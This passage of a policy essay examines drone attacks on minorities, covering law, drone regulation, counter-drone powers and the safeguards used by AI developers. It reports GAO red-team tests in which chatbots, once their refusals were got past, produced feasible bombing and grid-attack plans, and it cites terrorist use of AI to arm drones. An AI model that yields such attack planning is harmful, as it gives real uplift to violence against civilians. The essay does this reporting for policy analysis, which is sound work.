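Like Russell, supporters of a treaty want to prevent the weapons from being manufactured, so that none can reach terrorists. They do not expect terrorists to obey the treaty. Opponents reply that terrorists ignore treaties and can adapt civilian drones, which would stay on sale.

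The history of landmines gives both sides some support. Most governments have joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, although the United States, Russia and China never did. Since then, the open trade in factory-made mines has almost stopped, even among countries outside the treaty. But the treaty has not stopped armed groups in several countries from making their own mines, which now cause many of the casualties.

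A drone that reliably picks out people is much harder to make than a mine, so a ban on such drones would hinder a group without access to an army's stock more than a ban on mines would. But software is much easier to copy than a mine, and if an army's targeting program leaked, a later ban on production would not remove the copies already in circulation.

A treaty would do little to prevent attacks like those non-state groups have carried out so far, because their drones were, as far as anyone knows, piloted or programmed. It would help by making the rarest and largest attacks less likely. That is a good argument for a treaty, but a mosque that is already receiving threats needs other protection.

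A binding agreement on autonomous weapons could require countries to pass laws that help against terrorism, whereas a political declaration could only encourage them to. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires its members to make chemical weapons a crime at home and to control the trade in certain chemicals. Such laws let police arrest people for making or selling a weapon before anyone has used it. They don't guarantee prevention. Aum Shinrikyo made nerve agent before the convention came into force, but Islamic State used chemical weapons after it.

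### Terrorism, hate crime and genocide law

The law classes an attack as terrorism because of its purpose, whatever weapon is used. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 covers serious violence meant to influence the government or intimidate "the public or a section of the public" to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. An attack meant to frighten Muslims or gay people fits the phrase "a section of the public".

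Terrorism law is most useful before an attack. In Britain, preparing an act of terrorism can bring a life sentence, even if the plan is far from complete. Paterson and Khalil mention a PhD student whom British police arrested in 2023 over drones he was making for Islamic State. A court later jailed him for life.

Hate crime law depends on why the attacker chose the victims. The main American statute, the Shepard-Byrd Act of 2009, covers violence against people because of their "actual or perceived" race, religion, sexual orientation or disability, among other traits. The word "perceived" means an attacker can still be charged if he, or his software, mistakes a Sikh for a Muslim. The act also covers gender but not age, so it would only partly fit an attack on men and boys of particular ages.

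Prosecutors can often use both kinds of law, or combine one of them with murder charges. The Christchurch gunman pleaded guilty to 51 murders, 40 attempted murders and a terrorist act. The United States defines domestic terrorism in law but has no general crime of that name, so prosecutors there depend more on charges involving hate crimes, explosives or support for a listed foreign group.

If a drone attack crosses borders, the 1997 convention against terrorist bombings may apply. It requires member states to prosecute or extradite people who deliver an explosive or other lethal device to a public place with intent to kill or seriously injure. A drone carrying a bomb would count as such a device.

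#### Genocide

Genocide requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "in whole or in part". The 1948 Genocide Convention applies to private individuals as well as officials, so a terrorist can commit the crime. In 2021 a German court convicted a member of Islamic State of genocide over the death of a five-year-old Yazidi girl. One death was enough because he acted as part of a wider campaign to destroy the Yazidis, a religious minority in Iraq.

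A lone attacker who kills worshippers out of hatred would be harder to convict of genocide, because he might want to frighten the group or drive it out rather than destroy it. The rules of the International Criminal Court also require either a pattern of similar acts or an act that could alone destroy the group. Few lone attackers with a gun could meet the second condition, but Russell's imagined massacre of a whole city's minority might.

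The Genocide Convention does not cover groups defined by sexuality, sex, age or political opinion. Killing people at a Pride parade would therefore not be genocide, however many died. It could be a crime against humanity, whatever group the victims belonged to, if it were part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians under the policy of a state or organisation. In a civil war, deliberately attacking civilians is also a war crime, whether a state or a non-state group does it. These laws would cover the killings in northern Rakhine and El Fasher if investigators could prove who gave the orders and why.

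### Rules for drones and their makers

Drone rules work better against careless pilots than against terrorists. Remote identification (remote ID) makes a drone broadcast its identity and location as it flies. The United States requires it for most registered drones, and the European Union introduced it for many drones in 2024. Japan requires it for drones over 100 grams.

According to SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (2026), Mike Torphy, an FBI official who works on drones, told American police chiefs that remote ID would catch only the "careless and clueless". He said they made up about 99.5% of the people his officers encountered. Remote ID is still useful because police who can quickly rule out hobbyists have more time for the drones they can't explain. Paterson and Khalil suggest that guards could also treat an unidentified drone near a sensitive site as potentially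 hostile. That would be a reasonable ground for investigating the drone, though a poor one for bringing it down over a crowd.

Built-in flight limits, known as geofencing, use a drone's location to keep it out of restricted areas. In November 2025 the Chinese company DJI, which has about 70% of the world's consumer drone market, announced that it would replace its hard limits with warnings everywhere, so its drones would no longer prevent pilots from taking off or flying in restricted areas. Paterson and Khalil see this as proof that a safety rule is weak if it depends on a manufacturer's cooperation. They want governments to allow drone sales only after officials have checked the safety features, and they want the governments of the largest markets to agree on a common standard.

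DJI's decision probably matters more for airports than for minorities. The restricted areas were mostly airports, prisons and other sensitive sites, and included few synagogues or community centres. Temporary limits around a large festival could have given some protection, but mainly against people who would have broken the rules by accident.

In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment in the United States, put DJI on a list that keeps its new products off the American market. People can still fly the DJI drones they already own. In July 2026 the commission was considering a draft that also dealt with components from listed companies, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The restrictions are meant to reduce the national security risk of relying on foreign equipment, not to stop terrorists, though they may make cheap drones scarcer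 for everyone, including police forces and rescue services that use DJI models.

Paterson and Khalil also propose an international database of prohibited designs for 3D-printed drone parts, so that printer makers and file-sharing sites could block them. They acknowledge that many such parts have ordinary uses and that broad restrictions would hurt hobbyists. A short list of clearly dangerous designs would avoid much of that harm, though it would need frequent updates.

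### Who may stop a drone?

Until December 2025, no state or local police officer in the United States could legally bring down a drone. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and the Evolving Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Landscape* (2026) explains that an officer who jammed a drone might have broken laws on radio interference, and one who destroyed it might have broken laws against damaging aircraft. Even tracking a drone by its radio signals raised questions under wiretapping law. Only a few federal agencies were exempt.

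The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security could not meet the demand for counter-drone help. Since 2018, stadiums and other venues had asked them for it 121,000 times and received it 77 times, or about once per 1,600 requests, according to CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* (2026).

The Safer Skies Act of December 2025 gave trained state and local officers the power to act against drones. The FCC summarises it as covering threats to people, buildings, major events, critical infrastructure and prisons, so police could in principle use it to protect a place of worship or a Pride parade. The act also raised the penalties for illegal flights, and some serious or repeat violations of national defence airspace now carry up to five years in prison (DroneXL, 2025).

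The detailed rules came into force on July 1, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes two kinds of certificate. The first, which officers can earn online, allows them to detect and track drones and warn their pilots. The second, which requires a two-week residential course for most officers, allows them to take control of, disable or destroy a drone. They must first judge that there is a credible threat, and their response must be proportionate. They must also tell the aviation authorities within five minutes of switching on a system that can stop drones, and they have 48 hours to report any drone they stop or confiscate.

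These conditions are sensible in a country with crowded skies, but they limit how quickly police can gain the power. By July 1 the FBI's school had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies. In May its classes held at most 16 students, according to *American police leaders discuss the threat of malicious drones* (2026), published by the Police Executive Research Forum, a policing think tank in Washington. At that size, a school running two-week classes back to back all year would train 416 officers annually, and would need more than 40 years to train one from each of the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States. Local police will lose the power at the end of 2031 unless Congress renews it (FCC, 2026).

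The certificates are for police and prison staff, not contractors. A synagogue may hire private guards, but the act does not let them jam or bring down a drone. They have to call the police and hope that a certified officer with approved equipment is close enough to help.

#### Other countries

Britain acted earlier than most countries, after drone sightings closed Gatwick Airport in December 2018. A 2021 act gave police more powers against drones, and the government has restricted flights around several sensitive sites. Paterson and Khalil consider Britain arguably the most active country in this field.

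In March 2026, Germany was changing its aviation security law so that the armed forces could stop drones over critical infrastructure, and was drafting reforms to equip its police. Australia was buying counter-drone systems for its armed forces, some for domestic use, and considering similar powers for its police. Its communications regulator bans jamming devices, with narrow exceptions.

The European Union has planned a shared network to detect and stop hostile drones, often called the Drone Wall. Paterson and Khalil described it as stalled for lack of coordination and political support. Its main purpose is to stop Russian drones from crossing the border. An extremist attacking a mosque in his own city would not need to cross that border, and Paterson and Khalil doubt whether the network would work against drones launched inside Europe.

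### The 2026 World Cup

The football World Cup in June and July 2026 was the largest test so far of American counter-drone measures. Unmanned Airspace's *More than 700 unauthorised drones seized* (2026) reports that aviation authorities set up nearly 250 temporary flight restrictions around stadiums, fan festivals, hotels and training grounds. The federal government gave the 11 host states $250 million for equipment and other costs. Los Angeles alone received $9.8 million, according to *Notification of Subrecipient Allocation* (2026), a letter from California's emergency office, Cal OES.

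By July 15 the FBI had detected nearly 1,600 illegal drones around the World Cup venues, and by the end of the tournament the authorities had seized more than 700 (Police1, *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*, 2026). None of the seized drones was reported to have carried a weapon.

The lack of major incidents at the World Cup, which the FBI's director celebrated, proves little about how the defences would cope with a terrorist. CSIS observed during the tournament that the command system had so far faced only hobbyists. The threat was real, since prosecutors charged five men that June with plotting to fly explosive drones over a martial arts event at the White House. The World Cup does show that police can find many drone pilots when they have enough money, staff and time to prepare.

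#### "A Clear and Present Danger"

The Police Executive Research Forum's September 2026 report, *A Clear and Present Danger*, draws on the May meeting and on answers from 269 police agencies. In the foreword, the forum's director, Chuck Wexler, compares the danger with the failure of imagination before September 11 and warns against mistaking "the absence of an attack for the absence of a threat".

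The most widely quoted figure is about 23,000 illegal drone flights a month, recorded by New York's police. A New York police chief gave that number at the May meeting. It covers June and July of the previous year, summer months when more people fly drones. New York also bans most take-offs and landings without a permit, so a tourist's flight to film the skyline could count as illegal, as SmarterArticles points out in its summary of the report.

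The forum also cites about 2,800 drone incursions around American football stadiums in the 2025 season. CSIS reports about a dozen in 2017 and 2,845 in 2023. Some of that rise must reflect better detection, because the league has required drone sensors at every stadium since 2021. The 2023 and 2025 figures are more comparable, and the number seems to have levelled off between them.

According to SmarterArticles, the forum acknowledges that the United States has not had even the small drone attacks that have injured people elsewhere. The forum's report contains little about AI, although press coverage emphasised it. The report's large numbers mainly show how hard it would be to notice one hostile drone among thousands of harmless ones.

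After its May meeting, the forum published recommendations for local police, which include putting one person in charge of drone threats, recording incidents in a standard way and buying systems that work with those of neighbouring forces. These steps are all cheap compared with equipment, but none concerns places of worship or the communities that extremists threaten. A police force could also ask those communities which dates and gatherings worry them most.

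### Why protection comes in layers

Each protective measure fails in some circumstances, so security planners combine several. Investigators try to find plotters before they attack. Flight restrictions make an unexpected drone easier to notice, sensors can detect it, and officers search for its pilot. If a drone gets through, police may try to stop it, and people on the ground take shelter. Colonel Serhii Bolvinov of the Ukrainian police told the May meeting that there was "no single magic pill" against drones. Ukraine has had more practice defending against them than any other country, and nets now cover some public areas in Kharkiv.

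Stopping the drone in flight is the hardest step to carry out at short notice. World Cup officials expected to have about 90 seconds between detecting a drone and having to decide what to do. In that time, an officer has to judge whether the drone is a rare threat. The FBI estimates that all but about one in 200 of the pilots officers meet are merely careless, and even that one may be a smuggler or a journalist rather than an attacker.

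Stopping a drone over a crowd could hurt the people below. If it is shot down over a stadium, the wreckage may fall on spectators. Jamming can interfere with ambulance crews' radios, and the drone still has to come down somewhere. For these reasons, organisers of the World Cup preferred systems that caught a drone in a net or took control of it and landed it. Even with these systems, one agency's equipment may interfere with another's signals.

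No country can give every possible target this kind of protection. Counter-drone systems cover a small area and need people to watch them constantly. The United States has more than 350,000 religious congregations, and many meet on the same morning. If the whole $250 million World Cup grant had gone to them, each would have received about $700, with nothing left for schools, shops, parades or funerals.

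Local police face continuing costs after they buy equipment. The Monroe County Sheriff's Office in New York State said its county would need, among other things, specialised equipment, coordination with federal agencies and lasting funding. The World Cup grant runs until September 2028 but does not pay for upkeep after that, and CSIS doubts that every host state will keep its equipment and trained officers.

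Authorities therefore have to choose where to send counter-drone teams. It makes sense to send them to large outdoor gatherings and places under a specific threat, and to rely elsewhere on measures that work against many kinds of attack. The Center for Internet Security's *From the Ground to the Air* (2026) recommends that organisers of concerts, demonstrations and festivals, as well as major sports events, include drones in their security plans. Organisers of a small festival may only need to agree who will call the police and where people should go.

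### Places of worship and community events

Most money for protecting minorities pays for guards, cameras, alarms, gates and stronger doors. In the United States, the Nonprofit Security Grant Program helps places of worship and other non-profit organisations at high risk of attack. It had $274.5 million for 2025, only slightly more than the World Cup host states received for counter-drone measures. In 2024 the British government promised £72 million for Jewish sites and £117 million for Muslim ones, both over four years.

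This spending makes sense even if drones become more common, because most attackers use other methods. In October 2025 a man drove a car at people outside a synagogue in Manchester and attacked them with a knife. Worshippers held the doors shut and kept him out. Two members of the congregation died, one from a police bullet. A locked door would not stop every drone, but a solid building protects people much better than a car park or open courtyard.

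The most useful cheap measure against drones is a plan for getting people indoors and away from windows. Ordinary evacuation drills may do the opposite, since they send everyone outside to gather in one place. Staff need to know whether to shelter or evacuate, and they need a way to tell everyone at once, including people who are deaf or don't speak the main language.

Britain will soon require such plans at many sites. The Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025, known as Martyn's Law after a man who died in the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, applies to premises where at least 200 people may be present at once. These premises will need procedures for evacuating people, bringing them inside, locking the building and passing on information. Most venues that hold 800 or more people must do more, but places of worship of that size have only these basic duties. Parliament wanted to spare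 congregations the expense, but the exemption leaves some of the most likely targets with lighter duties than a large theatre.

Outdoor events are harder to protect. A Pride parade on open streets has no tickets or gates, so it would normally fall outside the act. Organisers can ask for a temporary flight restriction and a police team to look for drone pilots, and can ask the owners of nearby buildings to let people in during an emergency. Moving the event indoors would make it safer from drones, but it would also take the parade out of public view, which would defeat much of its purpose.

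Grants also favour organisations that can write a good application. A large synagogue may have a security committee and a paid administrator, while a mosque above a shop may depend on volunteers who have never heard of the fund. Governments could reduce that gap by offering inspections and help with forms. Community bodies such as Britain's Community Security Trust, a Jewish charity that trains volunteers and advises other faiths, already do some of this.

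### Surveillance of the people being protected

Minorities have reason to worry about how police use security powers. After September 11, New York police sent officers and informants into mosques, cafes and student groups to gather information on Muslims who were not suspected of any crime. In 2012 a senior officer testified that the unit responsible had not produced a terrorism lead in more than six years. In Birmingham, England, police used counter-terrorism money in 2010 to put up more than 200 cameras in largely Muslim districts, and removed them after residents protested.

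Both programmes damaged the trust that protection depends on. A congregation is often the first to notice a stranger photographing its building or a young member drifting towards violence. People who believe the police are spying on them may not report what they notice.

Counter-drone equipment can be much less intrusive than an informant, because it is used to find drones and their pilots. But a camera that turns towards a drone may also film the people below it, and police may want to fly their own drones over a threatened event. Footage of a Pride parade could harm someone who has not told his family that he is gay. Before the event, organisers and police should agree on what they will record, who may see it and when they will delete it.

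The American rules of July 2026 offer some protection by requiring each agency to adopt a policy on storing and sharing data, and by forbidding officers to use counter-drone powers "solely" to monitor or disrupt people exercising their constitutional rights to speech, assembly and religion. The word "solely" leaves a large gap, since an officer who also has a security reason can still watch a demonstration. Removing the word would be difficult, because almost any measure that protects a religious festival involves watching people exercise their rights. Independent checks on what police do with any recordings would be a better safeguard than relying on their stated motives.

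## What can AI developers do about it?

AI could play two roles in a drone attack. Software on the drone might steer it, keep it on a target or recognise people, and the attacker might consult a general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, while preparing. Companies that build large models mainly influence the second role.

Software on a drone has to run on a small onboard computer, so it is often a small program trained for one task. Programs that detect people in video are free to download, and film crews and rescue teams use them. Once someone has downloaded a program, its developer can't take it back or see how it is used. A large general model usually runs on its company's own computers, so the company can train it to refuse harmful requests, check what customers ask and close the accounts of those who misuse it.

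An attacker can avoid all of this by downloading a general model too. An article in War on the Rocks warns that free models that can run on fairly simple devices will be "catnip for violent non-state actors". The article discloses that its author co-founded a firm that sells safety services to AI companies.

### The GAO tests

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested whether popular AI platforms would help plan an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two produced information for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced plans to attack the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with guns. Each platform took less than 12 hours, and GAO confirmed through research, surveillance and interviews with experts that the plans were feasible.

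Every platform's safeguards responded, for example by refusing or by suspending an account, but the investigators got past them each time. None of the information was new. GAO is concerned that the platforms turned it into a workable plan within hours, rather than weeks or months.

The investigators ran the experiment only once on each platform and did not disclose which platform produced which plan, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). One run is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but not how often it does. The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests. The drone plan also targeted stationary equipment, so it is weak evidence about whether a chatbot would help someone find and kill members of a minority.

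Broader tests give a better idea of how common such failures are. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested more than 130 AI systems with hundreds of prompts imitating people organising terrorism. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 60% of the systems failed. The organisation had also found that models refused only 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases, according to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Neither the share of systems that failed nor the share of prompts refused measures how much the answers would have helped an attacker.

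### What former Boko Haram members said

Evidence from people who have used these models in a war is much rarer. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both of Boko Haram's main factions had set up AI units, and that operatives linked to Islamic State had trained selected commanders. The units had five to 20 people, and ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools.

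*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) explains that the interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026. They cover events from 2023 to about mid-2025.

In the podcast *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence*, by Byman, Bacon and Juelich (2026), Juelich said that AI had played a crucial part in arming the drones of Islamic State West Africa Province, one of the two factions. Armed drones were already used in war but were new to this group. It had experimented for a long time, searched the internet and received help from abroad, but the former members said that AI finally gave it the specific answers it needed.

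These accounts are the most direct evidence that chatbots have contributed to a non-state group's drone attacks. They count against Kempkey and colleagues' judgement that the expertise spreading from conflict zones has so far been human skill, not AI knowledge. The two are hard to separate here because people taught the commanders to use the AI. The former members talked about arming drones, not about making them choose their own targets.

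The former fighters interviewed may misremember or exaggerate, and a group's attacks can improve for many reasons besides AI. According to HSToday, the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. But ASIS quotes a passage from the study that appears to go further, crediting a combination of improvements with enabling coordinated drone attacks at multiple sites. Interviews alone are not enough to support that claim.

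Some people died while experimenting with explosives after apparently following a model's instructions, although it is unclear whether the instructions or the people carrying them out were at fault. Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar on the podcast, thinks AI is mostly making established groups 5% or 10%, perhaps 20%, better at some of the things they already do. She considers it an open question what a new group could achieve if it built its methods around AI.

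AI companies replied to the study that their safeguards had improved since the period it covers. Juelich accepts that some have, but points to evidence that people can still get past those of the latest models. Juelich proposes four measures:

- Minimum safety standards for all providers, so that a user whom one model refuses can't simply turn to another.
- Tests of safeguards against trained, organised groups as well as isolated users.
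- A centre where companies and governments combine signs of misuse that look minor to any one of them.
- More work by security agencies on which groups use AI and who trains them.

Juelich doubts that companies would agree on common standards by themselves, so governments might have to set them. A company could start on the second measure immediately, without any agreement, by hiring testers who share what they learn and try again after each refusal, as the commanders did.

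### Project Fetch

Neither GAO's tests nor Juelich's interviews compared people who had AI with similar people who didn't. That comparison is the best way to measure uplift, the extra ability an attacker gains from AI beyond what other sources already provide. The closest published experiment for robots tested a harmless task involving beach balls.

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked both to program four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. One team could use Claude, Anthropic's model, while the other had only the internet. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude took about half as long. Only that team made substantial progress towards the final goal, a robot that would retrieve the ball autonomously.

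According to Anthropic, the team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the team without it finished six. Claude helped most with connecting to the robots and detecting the ball, while the team without it did better at some of the manual control. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, which isn't necessarily an advantage.

The experiment's one real strength as evidence about terrorism is that the second team could search the internet, so the comparison measured what Claude added to other sources. But each team had only four people, so one especially good programmer could account for much of the gap. People who work at an AI company are also far better prepared than most extremists, so Claude might help an extremist either more or less than it helped them. Their task was harmless, so Claude had no reason to refuse. Finding a ball on the ground is also much easier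 than recognising a person's ethnicity from the air.

In June 2026, the follow-up *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) returned to the tasks with a newer model and removed most of the human work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Makes 'Fetch' Happen As New Claude Models Beat Human Teams* reports that in three trials, a researcher mainly connected a laptop to the robot, typed the first prompt and approved commands, and that the model beat the previous year's human teams.

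Project Fetch makes it less reassuring that small groups lack engineers, because in 2026 the model did work that had needed a team in 2025. The project doesn't show how much a model would shorten the six to eight weeks that Russell estimates it takes to build a single weapon.

### Do the rules cover a drone attack?

Companies forbid customers to use AI for terrorism, but they have promised much less about testing for it. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) compares the usage policies of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which list what customers may not do, with their risk frameworks, in which the companies commit to look for certain dangers and add protection if they find them. California's SB 53, which has governed the most advanced models since January 2026, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also focus on a few kinds of disaster.

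| Rule | What it names | Is a drone attack on civilians included? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policies of the three companies | Terrorism | Yes |
| Risk frameworks of the three companies | Mainly chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks, and AI acting against its developers' wishes | Not as a separate risk |
| EU code of practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Not by name |
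| SB 53 | Certain ways a model could help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage | Only in unusual cases |

OpenAI's framework mentions terrorists only as people who might use chemical, biological or similar weapons. Companies do some testing outside their frameworks. Heath notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have included extremism in the tests they publish with recent models, but have not defined the term.

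Under the EU code, developers should also consider other serious risks to public safety. A developer could include drone attacks among these risks, but the code is about harm on a very large scale, and an attack on one congregation would probably not qualify.

SB 53 counts expert help with a weapon only if the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. If a terrorist killed 100 people with ordinary explosives after asking a chatbot for advice, that part of the law would not cover the attack. Another part could cover it if he put an advanced model in charge of the drones and the model killed more than 50 people without meaningful human oversight. The law also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, which would include a lot of what GAO obtained.

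The EU's AI Act more directly covers the kind of software such a drone might use. With narrow exceptions, it bans systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to infer a person's race, religious beliefs or sexual orientation. Terrorists would ignore the ban, but it stops companies from openly selling such a product in Europe. The act does not apply to AI made solely for military use, so a weapon that an army lost or gave away could still contain similar software.

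Heath wants companies and governments to treat terrorism as a separate risk, with regular tests and permanent staff. He runs a startup that works on safety testing and has consulted for OpenAI and Anthropic, so he might benefit if they agreed. His comparison of the documents is still useful because it shows that a company could keep every promise in its framework without checking whether its model helps with drone attacks.

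### Why biological and cyber risks get more attention

The main reason is scale, since an engineered disease could spread far beyond where it was released, while a drone with a small bomb harms only people close to it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that both developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern.

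The other reason is that AI may add less to a drone attack than to a biological attack or a cyberattack. Very few people know how to make a biological weapon, so instructions from a model could remove a major obstacle, although an attacker would still need a laboratory and materials. In a cyberattack, the model might do nearly all the work itself. Hundreds of armed groups have already used drones without, as far as anyone knows, much help from AI. It is also easier for developers to test whether a model can answer questions about viruses or break into a computer than to test how much it would help with a drone attack, which depends on hardware and practice.

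These are good reasons to put biological weapons first, but not to leave conventional attacks out. An article in TIME argues that someone exploring a chemical or explosive attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, so a company that looks only for the worst disasters could miss early signs of one. Smaller attacks are also more likely than biological ones, and a minority facing threats has more reason to worry about them.

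### What each measure could reach

#### Refusals

Refusals work best against someone with little skill or patience who asks a well-protected model for help. The teenager accused of planning to attack Phoenix Pride might have been such a person, though Paterson and Khalil do not say whether he used AI. Trained groups are harder to stop, as the former Boko Haram members described.

If models refused everything to do with drones and recognition, they would hurt legitimate work, and students and small firms would lose more than a determined attacker. A program that follows a moving person can be used to film a skier or find a lost child, and a beginner connecting a camera to a robot needs the same help as the Project Fetch team.

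A narrower refusal would block fewer legitimate uses. Developers could help with software that detects people in images, which has many good uses, but refuse to help build drone software that sorts strangers by ethnicity or religion, which has very few. They would need to allow for audits of biased software, such as Buolamwini and Gebru's "Gender Shades," which compared error rates by gender and skin type.

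#### Watching accounts

A company that monitors accounts can notice a pattern across several questions, such as a user who asks about drones one day and the timetable of a mosque the next. ABC News reported that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model. A company can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. If a user has accounts with several companies, each company sees only part of the pattern, and Juelich's proposed centre would help with this problem.

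False alarms are the main drawback of filters. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and a filter wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand. Staff would have to rule out about 1,000 innocent people for every attacker. Many would be drone engineers, novelists or volunteers working out how to protect their synagogue. A filter that reacted to Arabic or religious language would mostly flag Muslims, including some of the people it was supposed to protect.

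#### Reports to police

Closing a user's account cuts off one source of help, but the user can still go elsewhere. A developer can also refer the user to police, who can visit him, search his home or warn his target. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans*, 2026). The total does not show how many referrals concerned terrorism or led police to a real plot.

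Reporting users to the authorities is most useful when police can reach them, which is true of most lone extremists but few commanders in the forests of north-east Nigeria. Reports can also do harm in a country that punishes homosexuality or persecutes a minority, because passing on users' conversations could expose the same people whom extremists threaten. Companies should therefore set a high threshold for reporting and consider which government will receive the information.

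#### Limits on open weights

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model privately and alter it. The developer's last chance to prevent misuse is therefore before it releases the weights. It can test the model, remove some dangerous material from the training data or keep the weights to itself. These decisions matter because CSIS expects terrorists to rely overwhelmingly on commercial and open tools rather than develop advanced systems of their own.

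White House officials told companies in August 2026 that a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models before release would not include open-weight ones, according to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can't correct a mistake in copies that people have already downloaded.

Restricting large open models would do little to limit access to the software on a drone, which is much smaller and already widely available. It would also do considerable harm to robotics research, since a rescue drone that loses its connection in a collapsed building needs a model it can run on board. A fairer limit would apply to the most capable general models and to programs made to sort people by ethnicity or religion, and would exempt ordinary navigation and person detection.
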